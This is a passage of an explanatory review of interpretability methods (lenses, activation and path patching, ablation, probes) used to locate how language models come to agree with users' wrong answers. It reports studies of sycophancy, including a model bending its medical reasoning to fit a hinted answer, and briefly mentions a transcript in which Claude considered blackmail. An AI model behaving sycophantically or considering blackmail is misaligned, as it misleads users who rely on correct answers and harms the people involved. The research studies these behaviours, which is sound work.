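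The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how each number in the middle vector affects each number in the final vector. The middle vector is at position $t$, and $t'$ is that position or any later one, so the lens also picks up words that the model might produce later. The researchers average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens so that $J_l$ reflects a vector's usual effect across contexts. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

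To compare the three lenses, they wrote six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate word, such as "Mars" in the colour question. The word never appeared in the prompt or as the model's next token. They counted how often each lens ranked it near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was modest on two sets, including the multi-step questions, and substantial on the other four, which included arithmetic and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

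The Jacobian lens also found directions with more influence on the model. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the plain or tuned lens's direction for the same word. In all three Claude models tested, swapping one intermediate word's direction for another's also changed the final answer more often with the Jacobian lens.

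The Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts, especially between about 38 and 58 per cent of the network's depth, where the logit lens mostly fails. But it is worse at predicting the model's output through most of the network, and the tuned lens predicts the output best of the three at every depth. In the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. The researchers still find the logit lens very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers.

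The developers ran these tests on their own company's models, although they have released code that works on open ones. The tests also don't show which lens would best track a user's suggested answer, because that answer is already in the opinion prompt, whereas the test words were deliberately left out of their prompts.

### Readable information and used information

A word can rank near the top of a readout without influencing what the model does next. In BLOOM, the repeated input token is readable in many layers but is not a prediction of the next word. Similarly, the plain lens could often find "Mars" in Claude's later layers, but intervening along its direction for that word affected the answer less than intervening along the Jacobian lens's direction.

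Conversely, a model can use information that a lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next, preceded by one of two questions. When the question asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens at any position in the passage. When the question asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model must have used the part of speech in the first case too, since its answer was an adjective. They saw the same pattern with verb tense, dialect and several other properties.

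Each lens is also limited to single tokens in its vocabulary, so it can show only part of a word that spans several tokens. In a transcript where Claude considered blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", the beginnings of longer words.

A sentence in the prompt can also affect the residual stream long before its effect shows in the lens. When Chlenski and colleagues removed a sentence from a prompt, the vector at the last position changed within the first tenth of the network, and the size of the change then stayed roughly constant. Its effect on the lens's true-or-false reading was small through the first half of the network, then grew by a factor of ten to a hundred in the last 30 per cent of layers, because the change turned towards the direction that separates the two answers. A flat lens curve in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that a user's opinion has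 had no effect there. The early change might have been irrelevant to the answer, and only an intervention on the model can show whether it was. In patching experiments on sycophancy, the user's opinion does act before its effect shows in the lens.

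## How is an attention head shown to play a role in a behaviour?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, and a lens reading of the residual stream shows only their combined effect with the MLPs. Researchers have to separate the heads' effects to find which ones carry a user's opinion. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observational techniques, which read internal values without altering them, from interventional ones, which change a value and measure what happens to the output. Observation takes little compute and can suggest which heads to study, but showing that a head affects the answer requires an intervention.

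In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) combined most of these techniques to study GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits. The task, called indirect object identification, is unrelated to sycophancy, but later studies of sycophancy borrowed the study's methods.

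### Observing a head's attention and output

A head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$. With a scaling factor left out, the attention weights in this sum are

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the other half of the split that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. It gives every pair of positions a score, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights.

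The simplest test is to look at the attention pattern, the weights $a_{ij}$. In GPT-2 Small, three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name when the model was about to predict it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues called them name-mover heads because they copy the name to the last position. But two other heads also attended to the names and lowered the names' logits, and the attention patterns would not have shown this difference.

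A head's output can also change while its attention pattern stays the same. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared prompts where the user states a wrong answer with prompts where the user states the right one. The most important heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, attended to much the same positions in both cases, mainly punctuation and fixed template words. The difference in their outputs came from the vectors $x_j$ at those positions. An attention pattern therefore shows where a head copied from in a particular run, but not what it copied or whether that mattered.

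Direct logit attribution measures what a head contributes to an answer's score. It is the logit lens applied to one component's output instead of the whole residual stream. On the helium question, where D is right and the user suggests B, a head's contribution to the gap between them is

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{head}(i)}{\sigma}\, G\, (u_D - u_B)$$

Here $u_D$ and $u_B$ are the columns of the unembedding for the two letters, $G$ is the fixed rescaling in the final normalisation, and $\sigma$ is the size of the final vector, held at its value in that run.

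The more a name-mover head attended to a name, the larger its contribution to that name's logit tended to be (the correlation was above 0.81). The researchers also checked the weights by taking the vector for a name after the first layer, multiplying it by a head's $W_{OV}$ as if the head attended only to that name, and applying the unembedding. For name-mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that these heads copy names in general and not just in the test sentences.

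Direct logit attribution misses heads that work through other heads. For example, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". These four heads strongly affect the answer, but they were not among the few late heads with a strong direct effect on the logits.

A third measure ignores the unembedding and records how much a head's output changes between two conditions. Pandey's version, the write-norm, is

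$$w = \big\lVert (\bar{v}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_{\text{right}})\, W_O \big\rVert$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the head's average internal result over prompts with a wrong or a right opinion, and $W_O$ is the part of $W_{OV}$ that writes this result into the residual stream. The measure picks up a change in any direction, and one run per prompt is enough to score every head at once.

A large change may still have no effect. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the write-norm's correlation with the effect of patching the same heads was between 0.41 and 0.61, so it accounted for only 17 to 37 per cent of the variance in the patching effects. Pandey left another model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, out of the head-by-head analysis because heads in its first layer wrote vectors about 100 times larger than those from heads elsewhere and dominated the ranking.

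The write-norm doesn't show what information changed. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the head's output. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict one of four answer letters. Each output vector had more numbers than they had prompts, so they first reduced each vector to ten numbers that captured most of its variation. They trained four probes for each head, two under the plain prompt and two under the opinion prompt. In each pair, one probe predicted the correct answer and the other predicted the user's answer.

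They tested each probe on questions that were not in its training data. Some letters were the right answer more often than others, so a probe could beat 25 per cent accuracy without any useful information. To find the real baseline, they shuffled the labels, retrained the probe and repeated this 20 times. A probe that clearly beats its baseline shows that the head's output contains the answer in some form, but the rest of the model may not use it.

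### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a head's output. The experimenter runs the plain prompt and saves the head's output at the last position, then runs the opinion prompt and records the logits. In a third run, the experimenter repeats the opinion prompt but replaces the head's output with the saved one. Later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, so the change in logits between the second and third runs is the head's total effect, including its influence on other heads and MLPs.

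Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's suggested answer. Chen and colleagues measure the effect of a patch as

$$\text{normalised logit difference} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Suppose that $\Delta$ is +3 under the plain prompt and −2 under the opinion prompt, so the user's sentence has moved it by 5. If patching one head brings it to −0.5, then

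$$\frac{-0.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{1.5}{5} = 0.3$$

Patching the head closes 30 per cent of the gap between the two runs. The model would still answer B, because $\Delta$ is still negative. To change the answer, a patch would have to close more than 40 per cent of the gap. A negative score would mean the patch pushed the model further towards the user's answer, and a score above 1 would mean it moved $\Delta$ past its value in the plain run.

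Dividing by the gap makes questions with large and small gaps comparable, but it can make tiny effects look large. If the opinion had moved $\Delta$ only from +0.2 to −0.1, a patch that shifted $\Delta$ by 0.09 would also score 0.3. The scores of separate heads need not add up either, because later layers respond to all the changes together. Two heads that score 0.3 each might close much more or less than 60 per cent of the gap when patched together.

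The effect of a patch depends on the pair of prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that with the plain and opinion prompts, it replaces only the part of the head's output that depends on the opinion. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used an even more closely matched pair to study models that back down when challenged. In one prompt the user said "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and in the other "I do think that is true, are you sure?" Both prompts ask a follow-up question, so a difference between the runs reflects the user's disagreement rather than the presence of a question.

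Lincroft and colleagues describe a successful patch as evidence that the inserted value was sufficient to produce the change in the context of the target run. The patched value may still depend on the other 1,023 heads to have any effect. Patching in the opposite direction, from the opinion run into the plain run, would test whether the head can push a correct answer towards B, and could give a different score.

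The method also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a separate run for every head and every question. Pandey estimated that a full sweep of a model with 32 billion parameters or more would take over 50 hours of GPU time, and so patched the selected heads of the larger models as one group. Patching heads as a group does not show which of them were responsible.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head in layer 8 matters without showing how it affects the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching to test the routes of influence separately. To test whether an early head affects the answer through a particular later head, they replace the early head's output with its value from another prompt and keep the other attention heads' outputs at their original values. The change can then reach the later head only through the residual stream and the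 MLPs. They record the input the later head receives, give the head that input in a new run, and let everything after the head compute normally.

For the other prompt, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed any clue to the right answer. They began at the output of GPT-2 Small and worked backwards. After finding the name-mover heads, they looked for heads that influenced where those heads attended, and found the four in layers 7 and 8. Patching the routes from all four at once made the name-mover heads attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". Another round of path patching revealed the heads that pass those four the information that "John" has appeared twice. The complete circuit, the set of connected components that performs the task, had 26 heads.

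Path patching gives almost the same result as direct logit attribution when the path runs straight from the head to the output and everything else stays fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives this for a whole attention layer, where the change in an answer's logit equals the contribution of the inserted output minus that of the original. Chen, Huang and colleagues used this direct version on Llama-2 and Mistral chat models. They replaced one head's output, kept every other component at its original value, and measured the change in the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes, I'm sure". Their ranking of heads would therefore tend to miss those that influence the reply only through later heads.

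### Ablation

Ablation switches off a head and all its functions. The crudest version sets the head's output to zero, which can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant. Zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

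Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Every sentence in the name task repeats one name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task. The researchers therefore averaged over the sentences with three different names. McGrath and colleagues instead inserted outputs from 15 other prompts, one at a time. The effects of individual replacements varied widely, but on average they removed the layer's direct contribution.

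Patching and ablation can rank the same heads differently. A head that carries the user's opinion may also help with ordinary questions, and ablation removes that function while patching preserves it. Chen and colleagues therefore identify candidate heads by patching, then ablate them and measure accuracy under the plain prompt, accuracy under the opinion prompt, and how often the model gives the user's wrong answer. Without the plain prompt, they could mistake general damage for a reduced tendency to follow the user's opinion, because a model that had lost the ability to answer questions would also agree with the user less often.

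### Necessity, sufficiency and self-repair

A head is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying its output produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. If a model has two identical sets of heads and either can produce the answer alone, each set is sufficient but neither is necessary. Ablating one set would not change the answer, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

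Similarly, when Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, the model's average logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. They used path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now supplied the name. Of the eight with the strongest effect, four had closely resembled name-mover heads before the ablation, and the rest had behaved in various other ways. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop.

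McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they used the unembedding to measure its direct contribution to the top answer's logit, and ablation to measure its total effect. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers.

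To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct contribution of every layer after it. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, also reduced it less when an earlier layer no longer raised it. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If a layer directly added 2 to the answer's logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

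This experiment removed whole attention layers, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to single heads. Even so, the result means that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Self-repair can also reduce activation patching scores, because later layers can respond to the patched activation. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by measuring the intact model, but it ignores indirect effects.

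Pandey ran both kinds of test on heads that ranked highly for sycophancy and for judging false statements. The table gives the effects in per cent. A positive number is expected if the heads are sufficient (for patching) or necessary (for ablation).

| Model | Patching, selected heads | Patching, random heads | Mean ablation, selected heads | Mean ablation, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
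| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

The selected heads passed both tests in Mistral but only the patching test in the two larger models. Pandey attributes the failed ablation test to redundancy, since the selected heads are about 1 per cent of the 5,120 heads and others could take over. That is plausible, but the ablation results alone don't show that other heads took over. With redundancy, ablation would have an effect near zero, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the sizeable effect in the wrong direction in Llama-3.3-70B.

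A set of heads can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being the set the model relies on. In GPT-2 Small, the 26-head circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference with all other heads ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came at least as close to the full model's performance. But when the name-mover heads were removed from both, the full model did far better than the smaller circuit, so the smaller circuit had left out something the model could use. The 26-head circuit was also incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected it and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

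In an extreme test of sufficiency, Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the selected ones in order of importance. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 1,600 heads, restoring a single head made the model agree with users who were wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the intact model. This shows that the head can push the model towards agreement, but the altered model behaves too differently from the intact one for the test to explain much about how the intact one works.

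### Controls

Any ranking of 1,024 heads has a top ten, even if the scores are mostly noise. One check is to rank the heads separately on two halves of the data and compare the results. For Qwen2.5-32B, Pandey reports a correlation of 0.87 between halves, so the ranking was fairly stable.

Researchers also repeat the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen heads, to measure how much damage changing any heads would do. This control may not be enough, because heads with large outputs tend to have large effects whatever their function. Pandey therefore added a control group of random heads whose $W_O$ matrices were the same size as those of the selected heads. Zeroing the 13 selected heads in Gemma-2-2B shifted the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.22 for random heads and 0.61 for size-matched ones. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were 0.45, 0.01 and 0.31, so the selected heads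 had about 45 times the effect of random heads but only about 1.5 times the effect of size-matched ones. Size-matching is still imperfect, because two heads with equally large matrices can write outputs of different sizes on a given prompt.

Neither control can separate a head that carries the user's opinion from one that writes whatever answer the model has chosen. Both would score highly when patched from the plain run into the opinion run, because the final answer differs between the runs. Chen and colleagues solve this with a prompt that changes the correct letter without stating an opinion. On the helium question, they swap two labels but leave the option texts in place, so that Helium becomes (B) and Hydrogen becomes (D). A model that answers correctly now chooses B. They then patch each head from the plain run into this label-swapped run and calculate the same normalised logit difference.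 A head that writes the chosen letter should score highly in both experiments, while a head that carries the user's opinion should score highly only when the prompt states one.

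## At which layer does a user's opinion overtake the correct answer?

Early layer-by-layer evidence that a prompt can steer a model away from a right answer came from prompts that contained no user opinion. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new item to classify. The labels were all right in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, with positive sentences labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were wrong than when they were right.

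The researchers used the logit lens to read a classification from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on nearly all of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones, which the researchers call overthinking. Averaged over 14 datasets, stopping after layer 16 gave 47.7 per cent accuracy with wrong examples, against 37.4 per cent for the full model.

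Most of the drop in GPT-J's accuracy came from attention heads. Removing only the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent, while removing only the MLPs raised it to 38.0. Removing the late heads did not help in GPT-NeoX, a larger model. Halawi and his co-authors then searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Zeroing the five strongest closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap on average, with only a small loss when the examples were right. Zeroing five random heads made little difference. The selected heads also raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right label. The researchers named them false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier.

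In these experiments, the middle layers favoured the right answer more than the final output did. But a long list of consistent examples also defines a new task, and pretraining teaches a model to follow such examples. A user's opinion is a single sentence and may work differently. It is also unclear how much it matters that the opinion comes from the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this by having the user and an external source back different wrong options. If other sources sway the model as much as the user does, at least part of sycophancy is a general response to claims in the prompt.

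### The Decision Score

Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, applied the lens to user opinions directly. They analysed the layers of two of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer they took the lens logits of the four answer letters and calculated a Decision Score for each option *x*:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

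$l_x$ is the option's logit, $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all four logits are equal. The highest option always scores almost exactly 1 and the lowest scores 0, however close their logits are.

The Decision Score can make a negligible lead look decisive. In the invented helium readings, the logits at layer 10 are 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B, 0.9 for C and 1.0 for D. B's Decision Score is 1.0 and A's is 0.5, although their restricted probabilities are 0.28 and 0.25. At layer 20, B's probability has risen to 0.68, but its score is still 1.0. D's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although its probability stays at 0.25.

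Averaging over many questions partly solves this problem. If the logits were pure noise, the correct answer would come first on some questions and last on others, and its average score would be about 0.5. The averaged score can therefore show when one answer starts to lead consistently, but a tiny lead on every question would look the same as a large one.

In Llama, the scores under the plain and opinion prompts were similar in layers 1 to 10, and neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead. The scores diverged around layers 16 to 19, as the correct answer pulled ahead under the plain prompt and the user's answer pulled ahead under the opinion prompt, with a turning point at about layer 19. In Qwen, the shift came at layer 22 of 28.

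The word "overtake" is slightly misleading for Llama, because the correct answer never had a strong lead under the opinion prompt. Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging, although their abstract describes an "override of learned knowledge". By contrast, GPT-J's accuracy with wrong examples was higher in the middle of the network than at the end.

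Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama using restricted probabilities, which do not exaggerate small leads. The probability of the user's answer rises sharply after layer 16 (counting from 0) under the opinion prompt, and the probability of the correct answer rises sharply after the same layer under the plain prompt. The opinion changes which answer becomes readable but hardly affects the layer at which this happens.

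Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion reaches the last position before the answer does. They distinguish *opinion registration*, in which the model writes the stated opinion into the last position's residual stream, from *answer retrieval*, in which it writes an answer there in output-ready form. The lens can detect only answer retrieval, so they used activation patching at each layer to look for registration. The model's choice becomes visible at the layers where the lens curves separate, but its cause may lie in earlier layers.

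### Patching near the end of the network

Wang and colleagues argue that sycophancy develops in two stages. The Decision Scores shift at around layer 19, and then the model's representations change more deeply. They support the second stage with the KL divergence between the logit-lens distributions under the plain and opinion prompts. In Llama, this divergence is negligible until about layer 23 and then climbs steeply.

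The delay could also come from how it was measured. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and in middle layers the four answer letters may have very little of the total probability. Even a large change in their order would then hardly affect the divergence, while the same change would affect it strongly in layers where the letters dominate the output. The Decision Score ignores every other token, so it would show the change as soon as it occurred. The two measures could therefore be detecting the same change at different layers.

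To test whether the change causes sycophancy, Wang and colleagues patched the residual stream at the layer where the divergence peaks. For Llama, they report this peak near layer 23 in one place and at layer 32 in another, and they patched at layer 32, the last layer. For Qwen, they patched at layer 27 of 28. Replacing the opinion run's vector with the plain run's lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47 per cent.

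Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so patching in the whole vector there must reproduce the output of the run it came from, whatever the earlier layers did. The 47 per cent is close to Llama's agreement rate of 46 to 49 per cent in the same study's ordinary prompts where users state an opinion and describe their expertise. The experiment therefore confirms that the last vector determines the answer, which already follows from the architecture. Patching at layer 16 or 19 would have tested where the shift arises.

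### Medical opinions and the crossover layer

In the workshop paper *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) took multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam and added a wrong hint after the options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The other hints attributed the same wrong answer to a chief medical resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year medical student.

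All three models tested followed the hint more often as the rank of the person giving it increased. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B-it, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper describes these as questions the models answered correctly without a hint, which would mean a starting accuracy of 100 per cent, but also gives a baseline of roughly 60 per cent.

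When the prompt included the physician's hint, they used the logit lens to look for the first layer from which the hinted answer's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct answer's. The table compares these layers with the shifts that Wang and colleagues found when the opinion came before the question.

| Model | Layers | Position of the opinion | Layer of the shift | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
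| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | after the question | 17 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | before the question | about 19 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 42 | after the question | 28 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | before the question | 22 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | after the question | 29 | 81% |

The studies used different criteria and may number their layers differently, so gaps of one or two layers mean little. Their agreement on Llama is still notable because they used different questions and wording and placed the opinion in different positions. The layer where Llama shifts toward the user's opinion also matches the layer where the correct answer emerges when no opinion is given. The two Qwen models shift much later, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another, even at a similar size.

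Joswin and colleagues also conclude that authority changes the strength of the shift but not the layer where it happens. Their averaged curves don't support the claim about the layer. Under the lower-ranking hints, the hinted answer never overtook the correct one, so there is no second crossover layer to compare.

For each question whose answer the physician's hint flipped, they took the last position's vector at the crossover layer in the hinted run, subtracted the corresponding vector from the unhinted run, and added the difference to the unhinted run. The answer changed to the hinted one in 63 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Adding this difference exactly reproduces the vector from the hinted run, so the procedure is equivalent to activation patching. By layer 17 in Llama, the last position usually contained enough information to produce the wrong answer. In the remaining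 cases, the later layers presumably depended on the hint itself, which was missing from the patched run.

The average of these differences over all questions flipped at most 7 per cent of answers, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues infer that simple vector-based corrections cannot work. But the hints pointed to different letters on different questions, so averaging would cancel out most of the information about which letter to choose. A separate average for each hinted letter would have been a fairer test.

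### Does the user's expertise matter?

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about authority. They had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, and reported that agreement differed by at most 4.4 per cent in any model. They also tried the same descriptions in the third person ("A novice in..."). The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the user's wrong answer.

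| Model | First person, beginner | First person, advanced | Third person, beginner | Third person, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
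| Falcon-7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

In first-person prompts, claimed expertise made little difference in most models, although Pythia's rise of 7.2 points exceeds the limit stated in the paper. In third-person prompts, all four instruct models agreed more with advanced speakers than with beginners, by 6 to 11 points. In Llama, intermediate speakers had the most influence, at 37.6 per cent. The three base models, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, showed no consistent increase. Alignment training might explain this difference, but the base models also differ from the instruct models in developer, age and training data.

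The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Joswin and colleagues used only third-person hints. They suggest that a model may discount users' claims about themselves because anyone can make them. They also point out that a physician is a recognised social role, whereas Wang and colleagues used generic descriptions of skill, such as being "able to work independently on common tasks". They also suggest that the speakers' fields did not match the questions, but this is less certain because Wang and colleagues describe filling in "the MMLU subject" in each introduction, which could mean the subject of the question.

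The position of the user's opinion in the prompt may matter too. If the opinion comes first, it can affect how the model processes every word of the question. If it comes after the question and options, it cannot affect their vectors, but it is much closer to where the model answers. Neither study varied the position while keeping the wording the same, so the size of any effect is unknown.

A third study suggests that the effect of authority depends heavily on the model. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a user's tentative suggestion with one attributed to a Stanford professor. When the models had to answer directly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave up a correct answer 38 per cent of the time after the user's suggestion and 84 per cent after the professor's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 50.5 and 50.7 per cent.

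Wang and colleagues say they got this result because models do not encode expertise internally. They reduced Llama's vectors at layer 32 to their main directions of variation, then averaged them for each level of expertise. In the first person, the averages had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. The third-person vectors also clustered together regardless of expertise. Yet Llama's agreement in the third person differed by almost 14 points between beginners and intermediates. Its outputs could not differ unless its activations did, so the activations must have contained information about expertise in some form that this comparison missed.

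### Is the correct answer erased?

Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model erases the correct answer from its internal representations when it accepts a wrong hint. If so, nothing could recover that answer from the later layers.

The researchers trained linear and non-linear probes to predict the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without a hint, then applied the same probes to runs with one. On questions where Gemma resisted the hint, the probes remained almost perfectly accurate. On questions where it changed its answer, their accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after the crossover layer, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers reason that if even a non-linear probe fails, the correct answer cannot merely have moved to another subspace (a different set of directions in the residual stream).

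The probe's training data don't support this conclusion. When a model answers correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output. A probe trained on those runs could learn to read the chosen letter without learning anything specific to correctness. When a hint changes the model's choice from the correct answer, D, to B, such a probe would return B. It would score close to zero even if D were still fully represented elsewhere in the vector.

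A non-linear probe has the same limitation. It can learn complicated patterns, but only those in its training data, and none of the training runs contained a correct answer that differed from the model's choice. If the model stores the two answers in different subspaces when they differ, a probe trained without such cases has no way to find the correct one. The results show that the correct letter is no longer stored where it is in unhinted runs, but not whether it is stored elsewhere or lost.

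Testing for erasure would require probes trained on the hinted runs, with separate questions for training and testing. The baseline would also have to be 33 per cent, because the hint is always wrong and a probe could reach that accuracy by detecting the hinted letter and selecting one of the other three at random, even if no trace of the correct answer remained. Chen and colleagues trained probes under both kinds of prompt, but on the outputs of single attention heads.

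The layout of the medical prompts also means that the model could, at most, have erased the answer from the positions after the hint. The hint comes after the question and the options, so the vectors at those earlier positions are identical with and without it. Whatever the model worked out there remains available to later attention heads.

One of the paper's examples fits badly with erasure. Gemma had to predict the urine values of a patient with untreated type 1 diabetes. After a physician's wrong hint, it again correctly reasoned in writing that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the hinted option, in which bicarbonate is high. The medical knowledge was clearly still available, and the error came when the model matched it to an answer letter. This is a single hand-picked case, and the paper includes others in which the reasoning itself changes. In one, Qwen3-8B attributed a caramel-like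 odour to the wrong disease so that the hinted treatment would fit.

### Override and model size

Pandey argues that models register the user's error and agree anyway. Part of the evidence is a logit lens experiment on three models, using prompts in which the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey sorted the replies to wrong answers into those that agreed with the user and those that corrected the user. Pandey then used the lens to measure the log-odds between the two opposing replies (the logit of one minus the logit of the other) at every layer, averaged these log-odds within each group, and subtracted the agreeing group's average from the correcting group's.

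| Model | Layers | Largest difference | Layer of the largest difference | Difference at the last layer | Excess over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 26 | 20.12 | 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | 6.60 | 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80 | 1.86 | 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

In the two smaller models, the difference peaks before the last layer and then shrinks. Pandey interprets this as the same pattern found in the experiments with false examples, where a model computes the right answer and a later step overrides it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference is largest at the last layer. Pandey suggests that the override still happens in this model but is spread over many layers, so no single layer shows it.

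The measure doesn't establish an override even in the small models, because it compares different groups of trials. Suppose positive log-odds favour correcting the user. A difference of 20 in the middle of the network could come from averages of +24 for the correcting trials and +4 for the agreeing ones. The log-odds in the agreeing trials would then have favoured the right answer before a late override. But averages of +14 and −6 would give the same difference, and the log-odds in the agreeing trials would already have favoured the user's opinion at that point. Plotting the average for the agreeing trials across layers would distinguish these cases, because an override requires that curve to change sign.

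The difference could also shrink because the last layers bring all logits closer together, without changing which reply leads. Pandey checked the results by shuffling the labels of the two groups, and the observed difference exceeded the shuffled ones at 31 to 76 per cent of layers, depending on the model. This shows that the groups really differ, but it does not address either problem.

The trend with size is based on one model at each of three sizes, each from a different developer. Mistral's peak, at layer 30 of 32, is also near the end of the network, not in the middle. The trend would be more convincing if a second large model also had no early peak, or if the trend held across several sizes from one family.

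### Sycophancy during written reasoning

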